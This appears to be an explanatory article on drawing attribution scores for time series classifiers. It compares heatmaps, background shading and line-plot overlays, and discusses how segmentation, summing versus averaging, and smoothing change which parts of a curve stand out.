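# Line-Plot Overlays for Showing Which Parts of a Time Series Drove a Model's Prediction

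## Attribution scores and the line plot

A line-plot overlay marks, on the curve of a time series, which parts contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. The marks can be colour along the curve, extra thickness, a band around it or small bars attached to it. Each mark represents an attribution score, a number that a separate procedure calculates for every measurement in the series. Heatmaps, which show these scores as coloured cells, are more common.

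### Time series and classifiers

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat trace. Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023) write it as A = (a₁, a₂, …, aₘ) in *Bake off redux*, a large comparison of algorithms. Each aᵢ is a single number in a univariate series and a list of numbers in a multivariate one, such as the temperature, humidity and pressure at one moment. The order of the measurements matters more than their timing, and researchers use the same methods on sequences ordered by distance or by position around the outline of a shape.

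A time series classifier takes a whole sequence, such as a recorded whale call, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the species. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues, 2025) applies one to crimping, which joins a wire to a metal terminal by squeezing the terminal around it. A sensor records the force during each stroke of the press, giving a curve of 500 points after trimming. The classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs are averaged), sorted the curves into good joints, joints with missing strands and joints with trapped insulation, and got 95.9% of them right. But the label alone doesn't show a machine operator which of the 500 points mattered.

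### What a score measures

An attribution score is a number for one input value, stating how much that value contributed to one prediction. It is a *local* explanation: it concerns this curve and this output, and another curve with the same label may have quite different scores. Take an invented series of twelve measurements, which a classifier has put in class A:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
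|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The curve has one hump followed by a shallow dip. Most of the positive score sits on the two shoulders of the hump, points 4 and 6. The peak gets only 0.1, although it is the most noticeable part of the curve. The dip at points 9 and 10 has negative scores, so those values pushed the output away from class A. Not every method produces signed scores. *XAIVIER the Savior* (Šimić, Partl and Sabol, 2023), which presents a web tool for inspecting time series classifiers, separates methods whose scores run from irrelevant to relevant from methods whose scores also distinguish support from conflict.

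A high score does not necessarily mark where a fault was caused. In the crimping data, the researchers knew the true causes because they made the faults themselves, cutting one to three strands off the wire by hand before crimping. For the missing-strands class, the highest average score fell on the phase in which the tool rolls the terminal's flanks around the wire, and the compression phase that follows scored somewhat lower. The rolling did not cause the fault, but evidence of the missing strands entered the model's calculation in that part of the curve. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, explain that most methods measure association relative to some chosen reference, and that the result becomes causal only under assumptions about the data that authors rarely state.

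Attribution scores also don't guarantee that a model's reasoning is sound. In a scenario that Šimić and colleagues use to demonstrate their tool, a classifier of sensor curves from semiconductor production is perfect on its training and validation data but fails on new data. The high scores fall on a sharp spike at the end of each abnormal curve, but the spike is an artefact. The scores accurately show that the classifier relies on this useless feature, which is what someone debugging the model needs to know.

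### How methods calculate the scores

*Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2021) reviews how to draw attribution scores and sorts the methods that produce them into gradient, structure and surrogate techniques.

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when one input value changes slightly, that is, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ of the model's output f. A neural network supplies all these derivatives in a single backward pass, so the methods are cheap. The plain derivative has a blind spot: where an input has already had its full effect the function is flat, and the derivative is near zero even though the input mattered. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by starting at a reference input x′, the baseline, moving in a straight line to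 the real input x and accumulating the derivatives on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Propagation methods pass a quantity backwards through the network's layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and divides it among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input. If a neuron holds 0.9 of relevance and its two inputs supplied 2 and 1 units, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. DeepLIFT is similar but uses differences from the activations that a reference input produces.

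Perturbation and surrogate methods need no access to the model's interior. The simplest, occlusion, replaces part of the input and records how the output moves. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP borrows a rule for sharing credit from game theory, the Shapley value. It imagines the input values arriving one at a time in random order, notes how much the output changes when value i arrives, and averages that change over all possible orders:

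φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of values that arrived before i, and v(S) is the model's output when only those values are present. Twelve points have 4,096 possible sets S, which is manageable. Five hundred points have 2⁵⁰⁰, so software estimates the average from a sample, or gives neighbouring points a joint score. For tree-based models such as the crimping classifier, a shortcut uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

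The classifier limits which of these attribution methods can be used. In the comparison by Middlehurst and colleagues, a combination of MultiRocket and Hydra was one of the two algorithms that beat the rest. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) leaves out gradient methods because they do not work on Hydra and MultiRocket. Neural networks are just as current. *TimEE* (2026) presents a classifier that learns from labelled examples in its input, and reports that it tied for first place with the neural network InceptionTime across 128 datasets. A display that suited only gradient scores would not work for some of the strongest classifiers.

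### The sum and the baseline

Scores of the SHAP type have a property that matters a good deal for drawing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, call it local accuracy:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The term φ₀ is the base value, the output one would expect without knowing any of the inputs. The scores therefore add up to the output minus the base value. In the twelve-point series they add up to 1.0, with 1.3 in favour of class A and 0.3 against. If the output is in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds for a class, a common scale for classifiers) and the base value is 0.4, the scores account for the whole increase from 0.4 to 1.4, which is an increase in probability from about 60% to about 80%.

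Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also satisfy a sum rule of this kind, but plain derivatives do not. With additive scores, a score of 0.6 means twice the contribution of 0.3, and neighbouring scores can be added, so points 4 to 6 together contributed 1.2. With plain derivatives, only comparisons within one plot make much sense.

Integrated Gradients scores depend on the choice of baseline, as a small example from Sarpong and Commey shows. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Starting from the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients increases both values together, each derivative averages ½ along the way, and the scores are ½ and ½. Starting from (1, 0), only the second value changes, and the scores are 0 and 1. Both sets of scores are correct for the same model and prediction, but they differ because they compare the input with different baselines.

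*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stretch of a heartbeat trace has no natural "off" state. Earlier methods replace the stretch with a flat line, noise or an artificial signal of matching frequencies, and *GRAIL* argues that this choice often dominates the resulting explanation. A flat line is a poor replacement in a heartbeat trace because real traces are nearly flat between waves, and cardiologists read meaning into that. GRAIL instead generates a plausible replacement for each missing stretch. This makes the comparison more realistic, but it is still a comparison with something the method's user chose.

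The formula for Integrated Gradients also contains the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). With a baseline of zero, the summit of the twelve-point curve gets a multiplier of 8 and the dip a multiplier of 1, regardless of the model. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 13 methods applied to heartbeat classifiers. The size of the Integrated Gradients scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.69 with the size of the signal. For ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle, guidelines direct the cardiologist to the ST segment, a low stretch between two tall waves. One version of LRP put 4.6% of its relevance there. A variant that uses the sign of each input value instead of its size put 63.8% there, compared with 38.1% expected from random scores. These figures measure agreement with cardiology guidelines, which a network need not follow, so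 they don't settle which version describes the network better. But they do show that two pictures of the same prediction can highlight different parts of the heartbeat, even if both are drawn well.

### Finding room for the score

Attribution scores are easy to draw on a photograph. Each pixel already has a place on the page, so software can show the pixel's score as a transparent colour on top of it.

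A line plot uses horizontal position for time and vertical position for the signal's value, so neither is free to show an attribution score. Most of the plot is also empty. On a grid with one column per point and one row per whole number from 1 to 8, the twelve-point series occupies 12 of the 96 cells, and the other 84 contain no data to score. The score therefore needs another visual encoding, meaning a rule that turns a number into something visible, such as colour, width, length, or position on an additional scale. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the image heatmap does not transfer directly to line plots.

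The standard bar chart in the SHAP software leaves out the curve and ranks the inputs by score. This loses the order of the points, which is the only thing that gives them meaning. Hofmann and colleagues show such a chart for a force curve, with nine bars for individual points, each scoring between 0.01 and 0.02, and a single bar of 0.66 for the remaining 491. Menadjiev and colleagues make a similar complaint about results such as "sample 137 was important". In one of their heartbeats, two samples have exactly the same voltage but belong to different waves, and they can be told apart only by the samples around them.

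### Heatmap, background shading and line-plot overlay

A *heatmap* of the twelve-point series is a row of twelve coloured cells. Red marks positive scores, blue marks negative ones and white marks zero. Cell 4 is the strongest red, cell 6 is a little weaker, cells 3 and 5 are faint pink, and cells 9 and 10 are pale blue. A heatmap can be shown without a line plot, as in DAVOTS, a tool presented in *Interactive dense pixel visualizations for time series and model attribution explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2024). DAVOTS gives each series one row of pixels and draws the measurements as colours too, so that a whole dataset fits on a screen.

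*Background shading*, which XAIVIER uses, stretches those heatmap cells into vertical strips behind the line plot. The strip at point 4 is red from the bottom of the plot to the top, although the curve passes through it at only one height.

A *line-plot overlay* changes the curve or attaches marks to it. The curve could turn red at points 4 and 6 and blue at the dip, or grow thicker where the score is large. A bar could rise from the curve at point 4 and a shorter one hang from it at point 9. Gumpfer and colleagues put red dots on the heartbeat trace, larger and more intense where the relevance is higher. A *band overlay* surrounds the curve with a strip whose width, colour or both depend on the score. Hofmann and colleagues colour the strip and call it a pipe.

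One way to tell an overlay from shading is to change the measurements while keeping the scores fixed. If the peak drops from 8 to 4, for example, the overlay's marks move with the curve, while shaded strips stay where they were.

Authors draw this border in different places. In their 2021 review, Schlegel and Keim place a line that turns red at relevant points with heatmaps, but they put the pipe in a separate group of extended line plots. Gumpfer and colleagues draw dots on the trace and still write of heatmaps. Šimić and colleagues use "heat map" for colour behind the curve and contrast it with a line chart of the scores. The word "overlay" is also ambiguous, since *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the display in its user study as an overlaid heatmap. A study of "heatmaps" may have shown its participants strips behind a curve or colour on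 the curve itself, and often only the pictures show which.

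## Why heatmaps fit time series poorly

Schlegel and Keim argue in their 2021 review that heatmaps, which were borrowed from image data, suit time series poorly. They collected figures from published papers, including one of their own, and described what makes each one hard to read, but the review reports no experiment with readers. For the claim that heatmaps are hard to interpret even for experts, it cites *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019), in which Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues made that judgement about their own figure and then tested the scores by computer. The review also cites one reader study, but that study compared shaded plots with examples from the training data, not with overlays.

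Schlegel and Keim do not object to heatmaps on photographs and maps, where every score has its own location. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, draws heatmaps on a world map. It also offers contour lines, which leave colour free for a second layer such as the weather itself. Schlegel and Keim find a different fault with each of the time series designs in their review.

### Dots, strips and shaded backgrounds

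Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby, whose figure the review reproduces, explained a recurrent neural network (one that reads a sequence step by step) that classifies heartbeat traces. They replaced the line with a circle at each measurement, coloured between blue and red according to its score. Schlegel and Keim object that the colour gradient makes relevant points hard to pick out, and that later circles cover earlier ones. The overlap gets worse as the points get denser. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide, 500 points are two pixels apart. If the circles are ten pixels wide and drawn from left to right, each one on a flat stretch is covered except for a two-pixel crescent, and a strong score can almost vanish under the weak ones that follow it. According to the review, the design can yield first findings for short series.

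These circles rise and fall with the measurements, so they are a line-plot overlay, although the review lists them with heatmaps. The same is true of a line that fades from white to red, which the review criticises because the white parts are hard to see. Two of the review's criticisms of "heatmaps" therefore apply to line-plot overlays.

Assaf and Schumann used strips of coloured cells to show importance scores in *Explainable Deep Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series Predictions*. Their network takes nine quantities over 80 time steps, seven about the weather and two from sensors at a solar power plant, and predicts which of six bands the average power output will fall into. They calculated the scores with Grad-CAM, which takes the patterns detected by a late layer of the network, weights each by its gradient for the predicted class and adds them up. The result is a grid of 720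 cells, red for high scores and blue for low, and a separate strip for all nine quantities together.

According to the review, such strips help researchers look for patterns, but some of the patterns are hard to explain even for people who know the field. The review attributes this to the reliance on Grad-CAM alone. In their later paper on DAVOTS, Schlegel and Keim add that the display neglects the measurements themselves. Assaf and Schumann's reading of one grid shows why this matters. They report that, for a prediction in the lowest power band, the network attended to the plant's irradiance where it was very low. A red cell can show where the network attended, but a reader needs the irradiance curve to know that the value was low. Assaf and Schumann's method also sets negative contributions to zero, so a blue cell may mean that a value was irrelevant or that it was evidence against the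 predicted class.

Viton, Elbattah and colleagues (2020), in *Heatmaps for visual explainability of CNN-based predictions for multivariate time series*, used a similar display to explain predictions of death in hospital for about 13,000 intensive-care records. They found that the highlighted variables agreed with common medical knowledge. Schlegel and Keim object that the colours, which run from light blue to orange with black at zero, make the picture harder to read than the other displays.

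Background shading keeps the signal visible. Schlegel and colleagues used it to compare five attribution methods on one series, drawing the same curve five times with a different background for each method. According to the review, Raghunath and colleagues shaded heartbeat traces in a similar way. Their network, described in *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (2019), predicts whether a patient will die within a year. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues treated a heartbeat trace as an image with a single row of pixels, which let them run methods designed for photographs. They then coloured the background of each time slice.

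The reviewers judge that non-experts need more time to understand a heatmap because the coloured area is large and the line small, but they give no timings. They also point out that strips with high scores often stand right beside strips with scores near zero. This puzzles readers, who expect a model to have learned patterns that extend over time rather than memorised single points.

### Faults of the drawing, the scores and the explanation

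Some of these complaints are about how the heatmap is drawn, some are about the scores it shows, and some are about the whole idea of explaining a prediction by scoring its inputs. The review treats them all as reasons to look for a better visualization, but an overlay redraws the same scores, so it can help only with the complaints about drawing.

The large coloured area is a flaw in how shading is drawn. In the twelve-point series from the previous section, six points have nonzero scores. Shading colours their six columns from top to bottom, which fills 48 cells on the grid of 12 columns and 8 rows, but the curve passes through only six of those cells. An overlay colours only those six. It also shows the shape of the series, which a coloured strip on its own does not. If a series that stayed at 2 throughout had the same scores as the hump, their strips would be identical, but their overlays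 would show a flat line and a hump.

Colouring the curve also creates a distortion, because steep parts have a longer line and so get more colour. Between points 1 and 2 the example curve is flat, and the line is one unit long. Between points 3 and 4 it climbs from 3 to 7, and the line is √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 units long. If both steps had the same score, the steep one would get about four times as much colour. Shading has the opposite problem, because the coloured area depends on how long a stretch lasts, so a narrow spike gets less colour than a long flat stretch.

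A heatmap can show high scores next to low ones because of how the scores were calculated. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms*, Beck and John (2025) trained a network on single heartbeats, each 0.6 seconds long and made up of 216 values, so each value covers less than three milliseconds. They explained the network's prediction for one heartbeat with four versions of SHAP and drew the results as colour-coded maps. Permutation SHAP and Kernel SHAP, which alter the input and measure how the output changes, gave maps with abrupt changes that Beck and John thought might confuse users. Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP, which use the network's interior, gave smoother maps. Only the calculation differed, so the abrupt changes came from the calculation, and colouring the curve instead would have reproduced them.

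Smooth scores may be unreliable too. *Signal or noise?* (2026) reports a test of 12 attribution methods on 873,710 heartbeats, in which the scores from different methods correlated poorly with one another. When the researchers retrained the same kind of network from different random starting values, the new scores from most methods had a mean correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65 with the earlier ones. All the networks classified well, so a reader could get rather different pictures from equally good models. In the 2019 comparison by Schlegel and colleagues, the choice of method mattered as much. For one family of networks, flattening the stretches that SHAP scored highest reduced accuracy by 0.38 on their normalised scale. The reduction was only 0.02 for the stretches that LIME scored highest, less than the 0.04 for stretches picked at random, so even a careful plot of those LIME scores would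 have shown very little.

A jump in the scores can be noise, but it can also reflect how the model works. On the hump of the twelve-point series the scores are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, which an overlay would show as red, pale pink and red. If the model compares the two shoulders and ignores the summit, the gap is real. If the software estimated the scores from too small a sample, the gap may be noise. Replacing all three scores with their average of 0.4 gives a smooth red hump in both cases, which in the first case hides the fact that the model ignores the summit. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a reliability measure that penalises explanations for changing abruptly from one time step to the next. The paper makes an exception for genuine events in the data, such as an anomaly, and acknowledges that in some recordings neighbouring moments have little to do with each other.

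Menadjiev and colleagues object to scoring single samples, so they score whole waves of the heartbeat instead. This changes the scores themselves, and would tidy a heatmap as much as an overlay. The review credits a band overlay with easing the problem of high scores beside low ones, but that overlay shows aggregated scores. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the aggregation. A fair comparison would use the same scores for the heatmap and the overlay.

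Even if the scores were perfect, a reader couldn't tell from high scores at points 4 and 6 whether the model responded to the height of 7, the steep slopes or the distance between the shoulders. Jeyakumar and colleagues found that the methods sometimes highlighted flat sections of their shaded heartbeats instead of the spikes. They took this as a sign that models use features that people would not look at. That may be right, but a reader still can't tell from a coloured flat section whether its length, its level or its lack of a wave was important.

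Sometimes the evidence for a prediction isn't concentrated at any particular time. Suppose a classifier separates two machines by the pitch of a steady hum. Every stretch of the recording contains the same evidence, so faithful scores would be spread over the whole curve, and neither shading nor an overlay would make any part stand out. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) describes this kind of failure, in which the label depends on structure that individual time points don't show. Its remedy is to calculate the scores in another representation, for example by frequency. The hum would then have one high score at the frequency that matters, but the plot would no longer show the signal over time. For non-experts, Schlegel and Keim would replace attribution with counterfactuals.

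### Many series on one screen

The objections so far concern heatmaps of a single prediction. Heatmaps are good for checking whether a model treats hundreds of series alike. Schlegel and Keim themselves built one for this purpose, the DAVOTS system mentioned in the previous section.

DAVOTS shows each time series as one row of pixels. The row contains the measurements in time order, then the activations (the outputs of units in one layer of the network), then the attribution scores. A small histogram of the values follows each of these three blocks, and the last few pixels show the prediction. The scores use a two-sided colour scale with white in the middle, so strong scores in either direction stand out. The display starts with a hundred series, and the user can change the number with a slider.

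The patterns a user can see depend largely on the order of the rows. DAVOTS sorts them by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every series in its own group and repeatedly merges the groups that are most alike. The user chooses whether to compare the series by their measurements, activations or scores, and picks one of three distance measures. Series that merged early end up in neighbouring rows. If thirty of them have high scores at about the same time, their rows form a visible patch of colour, and the user can look across to the measurements to see whether the series have something in common there too.

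Schlegel and Keim compared ways of sorting the heatmap's rows for a network trained on FordA, a standard benchmark dataset. When they sorted the rows by score, patterns appeared in both the scores and the measurements. They interpreted these patterns as subsequences that matter to the classification. When they sorted by measurement instead, the patterns in the scores faded or disappeared. A user who tries only one order may therefore miss a pattern. These results come from the designers' own first explorations, and they report no test with other users.

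A line plot could not do this job because it needs height. In a row one pixel high, values of 1 and 8 would land on the same pixel. A hundred crimping curves of 500 points each have 50,000 measurements and 50,000 scores. Drawn as pixels, these fill two blocks, each 500 wide and 100 high, a small part of an ordinary screen. Stacked line plots 50 pixels high would need 5,000 pixels of height, plus room for bands or bars. Drawing all the curves on the same axes saves height, but then they cross, and the marks of one curve cover those of another. However, DAVOTS obscures the shape of the signal, since a hump is much harder to recognise from a change of colour than from a line.

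Having many channels, like having many series, favours a grid over overlays. Assaf and Schumann's grid holds nine quantities in nine rows, where an overlay would need nine separate plots. In *Visual Reasoning of Feature Attribution with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2019) describe building a tool for analysts who study why customers cancel a service. They first drew each customer as a line running across several axes, one per attribute, but found it too demanding to compare lines that ran in different directions. They settled on a grid of coloured matrices for comparing attributes and kept lines for showing how an attribute changed over time.

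### Why researchers still use them

Recent papers still use heatmaps, and not only for large collections. One reason is that the format carries over from image methods. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) adapts Grad-CAM to one-dimensional signals and keeps its last step, which overlays the map of scores on the input. Researchers also use heatmaps to compare attribution methods, as Schlegel and colleagues did with their shaded plots in 2019. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls saliency maps "a potent tool" and sets several side by side on a dataset where the right answer is known. The maps show at a glance that Integrated Gradients marks much larger areas than necessary. It matters little here if the colour dominates the signal, because the researchers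 want to compare the colour.

*ExECG* (2026), a software toolkit for explaining heartbeat classifiers, aligns its heatmaps with the waveform and lets the user combine the scores into bins of, for instance, 25 samples. The stated aims are to make the heatmaps easier to read and to reduce high-frequency noise. Binning addresses the speckle by changing the scores, which are still drawn in the same way.

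Studies of brain recordings often have to show many channels and many examples at once. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) averages the scores over all examples, then summarises them by channel and by time. Even so, the heatmaps take up so much space that the paper shows only a selection in the main text and puts the full set in an appendix.

Beck and John have the most direct reason for using a colour-coded map, because all five clinical professionals in their survey preferred one of the heartbeat to a display of counterfactual signals. The survey offered no other way of drawing the scores, so it supports showing clinicians which parts of the heartbeat influenced the model's prediction, but doesn't settle whether the colour should go behind the curve or on it.

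## Turning raw scores into values that can be drawn

A plot rarely shows attribution scores exactly as the attribution method calculated them. Software usually groups neighbouring points, adds or averages their scores, smooths the result and rescales it, and some software drops the minus signs. Each step can change which part of the curve stands out. Researchers have tested several of these steps by computer using only the scores, so their results apply to both heatmaps and line-plot overlays but do not show how people read either.

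### Slices in timeXplain

Scoring points in groups makes the calculation cheaper and gives the reader fewer values to take in. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, group the points before calculating anything. Their software divides the series into slices whose lengths differ by at most one point, then makes many altered copies of the series. Each copy keeps some slices and fills the others from the same positions in a substitute series, because most classifiers can't handle a gap. The classifier produces an output for each copy, and SHAP fits a linear model to the outputs:

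g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₖzₖ

Here k is the number of slices, and zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps slice i and 0 if it doesn't. The term φ₀ is the output for the substitute series alone, and φᵢ is the impact of slice i. As with SHAP scores for single points, the impacts add up to the output for the original series minus φ₀.

With three slices of four points, the twelve-point series from the first section has eight possible copies. Suppose the classifier gives these outputs, in log-odds:

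| Slices kept | Classifier's output | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1–4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5–8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 9–12 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1–4 and 5–8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1–4 and 9–12 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5–8 and 9–12 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| all | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Points 1–4 alone raise the output by 0.5 and points 5–8 alone raise it by 0.4, but the two halves of the hump together raise it by 1.3, which is 0.4 more than the sum of their separate effects. The linear model has no term for combinations, so it splits the extra 0.4 equally between the two halves. The resulting impacts are 0.7, 0.6 and −0.3, and the linear model's output is 0.2 too high for every copy that contains only half the hump.

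The fit weights each copy by how many slices it keeps. *Local Explanation Methods for Time Series Classification Models* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight of a copy that keeps s of the k slices as (k − 1) / [C(k, s) × s × (k − s)], where C(k, s) is the number of ways to choose them. With three slices, the six copies that keep one or two slices each get ⅓. With 30 slices, a copy that lacks one slice gets 1/30 and a copy that lacks half of them gets less than a billionth, so the copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the slices dominate the result.

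The impacts also depend on the substitute series, which serves as the baseline. Mujkanovic and colleagues tried a flat line at the average of all the data, the average value at each moment, random noise around either average, and real series drawn at random from the data. Like *GRAIL*, Nguyen and colleagues object that artificial replacements can be unrealistic, and they add that pieces of other series can be too.

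Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that overly coarse slices mislead because they combine influential points with irrelevant ones. In the example above, the boundary between points 4 and 5 splits the hump, and a plot of the impacts would mark the flat points 1, 2 and 8 about as strongly as the shoulders. If the slices are too fine, there are too many possible copies to test them all. Thirty slices allow about a billion, so the software has to work from a sample. If the sample is too small for the number of slices, the linear model fits noise, and the impacts become inaccurate. *timeXplain* recommends repeating the calculation and choosing the largest number of slices whose impacts stay stable enough. In their own experiment, Mujkanovic and colleagues used one slice for every five points, up to a maximum of 30. That rule would divide a crimping curve of 500 points into slices of 16 or 17.

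That experiment covered 61 datasets, with five series from each and seven classifiers. The researchers replaced many stretches of each series, one at a time, with real data from elsewhere and checked whether the fall in the classifier's output matched the impact assigned to that stretch. They scaled the results so that the best method for each classifier scored 1. The flat line and the noise around it did best for most classifiers, while the moment-by-moment average, which preserves much of the signal's structure, scored only 0.86 to 0.95. Compared with methods built for one kind of classifier, the slices were clearly worse in just one case, scoring 0.93 against 1. The researchers still recommend real series as the default substitute because the resulting impacts are easiest to interpret.

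These results are relative, so they don't show how faithful the best slices were in absolute terms. The number of slices also followed a fixed rule. The experiment supports the choice of substitute much better than it supports any particular slice length.

### Fitting segments to the signal

If the boundaries follow the shape of the twelve-point series, with segments 1–3, 4–6 and 7–12, the scores add up to 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. The whole hump then has one large value, and the flat start has a value near zero. All six points in the last segment still get the dip's score, although only two of them contributed.

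In *InteDisUX*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues look for such boundaries automatically by scoring single points first and then grouping them into segments. Their Segment-level Integrated Gradients score is the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores inside the segment, so the score of two merged segments is the sum of their separate scores.

Grouping inputs into segments after scoring can give different segment scores from grouping them before. For example, if a model multiplies three inputs, each equal to 1, with a baseline of zero, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each input ⅓, so the first two total ⅔. But if SHAP treats those two as one segment from the start, it gives that segment and the third input ½ each, because removing either makes the product zero. Plots of segment scores should therefore indicate whether the inputs were grouped before or after scoring.

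*InteDisUX* starts with many short, equal segments and tries merging each pair of neighbours. It picks the merge that makes neighbouring segments most unlike each other in shape, as long as faithfulness doesn't fall. Faithfulness is the drop in the network's confidence in the true label when the most important segment is reversed in time. The search stops when no merge qualifies.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets with five kinds of neural network. It was more faithful than LIMESegment, the best earlier method of its type, on all 12 datasets and more robust to noise on 8. However, the method searches for segments using the same faithfulness measure that the researchers used to evaluate it. Without that measure in the search, it beat LIMESegment on only 8 datasets. The researchers also applied their scores to LIMESegment's segments, and this combination beat the original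 LIMESegment on 11 datasets. Compared with that combination, segments chosen by shape alone were more faithful on 6 of the 12 datasets, no better than chance. Much of the improvement seems to come from the scores and the faithfulness measure, and little from finding natural-looking boundaries.

Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*. They compared equal segments with seven algorithms that look for changes in the signal, using five datasets and four classifiers. Equal segments were usually as good or better, and the researchers concluded that the number of segments matters more than how they are found. The main exception was a dataset of starlight measurements 4,767 points long, where three of the algorithms produced very uneven segments. Those three did worse than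 the others under one way of altering the series and better under another.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), however, got worse explanations with equal segments than with learned ones on both datasets they tried. Their method, *ShapeX*, trains a separate network to learn short patterns that help to tell the classes apart, then uses the places where these patterns occur as segments. This result is compatible with that of Papadeas and colleagues, because the algorithms they tested use only the signal, while *ShapeX* learns from the class labels, so its boundaries are more closely related to what a classifier is likely to use.

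*CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to patterns whose importance depends on the rest of the series. For example, a spike in a heartbeat trace may be normal during exercise but a warning sign at rest. On four artificial datasets where the relevant points are known, its scores matched those points 30% better on average than those of *ShapeX*. On real heartbeats the two methods were close (0.741 against 0.723), and *ShapeX* was ahead on two other measures.

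Learned patterns can mislead someone debugging a model, because *CoLaX* gives a score of zero to every point that its patterns don't cover. If the classifier relies on a recording artefact, as in the semiconductor example in the first section, and the pattern network hasn't learned that artefact, the plot will leave it blank. Equal slices are cruder, but they cover the whole curve.

### Sum or average

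Suppose one segment has two points that score 0.3 each, and another has six points that score 0.15 each. The longer segment ranks first by sum (0.9 versus 0.6), but the shorter one ranks first by mean (0.3 versus 0.15). The sum measures a segment's total contribution, and the mean measures how concentrated that contribution was.

A mark that runs along the whole segment, such as a band around the line, can show both the mean and the sum. If the band's width shows the mean, its area equals the sum, which is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the short segment and 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 for the long one. If the width shows the sum instead, the areas are 1.2 and 5.4, so the long segment looks 4.5 times as big although it contributed only 1.5 times as much.

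Papadeas and colleagues note that many tools copy a segment's score to every point inside it, which counts the score once per point. Dividing the score by the segment's length first keeps the total correct. In their tests, this improved the explanations in the vast majority of cases. It helped most where segment lengths varied widely and made practically no difference where they were equal. Mujkanovic and colleagues also divide by length when they compare scores for slices with scores for single points.

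When all groups have the same length, the sum and the mean produce the same ranking. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* averages the scores over each channel of a multivariate series to decide which channels to keep. Summing them would lead to the same choice because every channel has the same number of points. The fitted segments of the twelve-point series differ in length, so the choice between sum and mean changes the plot. The dip is a quarter as strong as the hump by sum (−0.3 against 1.2), but only an eighth as strong by mean (−0.05 against 0.4) because its segment includes four points that scored zero.

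### What smoothing can remove

Smoothing leaves every point with its own score but makes neighbouring scores more alike. A simple method replaces each score with the average of itself and its two neighbours. In the twelve-point series, this changes the scores of points 4, 5 and 6 from 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.27, 0.4 and 0.2. The summit, point 5, had a low score but is now the most strongly marked point on the curve.

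Other methods produce smooth scores from the start. *TimeREISE* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2022) generates random masks with far fewer time steps than the series, then stretches them to full length by interpolation, so that each mask fades gradually between hiding a point and keeping it. The masks vary in how much of the series they hide and in how coarse their patches are. The method multiplies the series by each mask and records the classifier's confidence in the class. A point's score is the average of these confidences, weighted by how much each mask kept that point. Since most masks treat neighbouring points similarly, those points get similar scores.

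To measure the effect, Mercier and colleagues calculated the average difference between neighbouring scores on 17 datasets. It was 0.027 for TimeREISE, 0.057 for occlusion, 0.109 for Integrated Gradients and 0.126 for LIME. They argue that smoother scores take less effort to interpret, though they didn't test this with readers. The measure is limited because a method that gave every point the same score would get zero, the best possible result, without showing which points mattered most.

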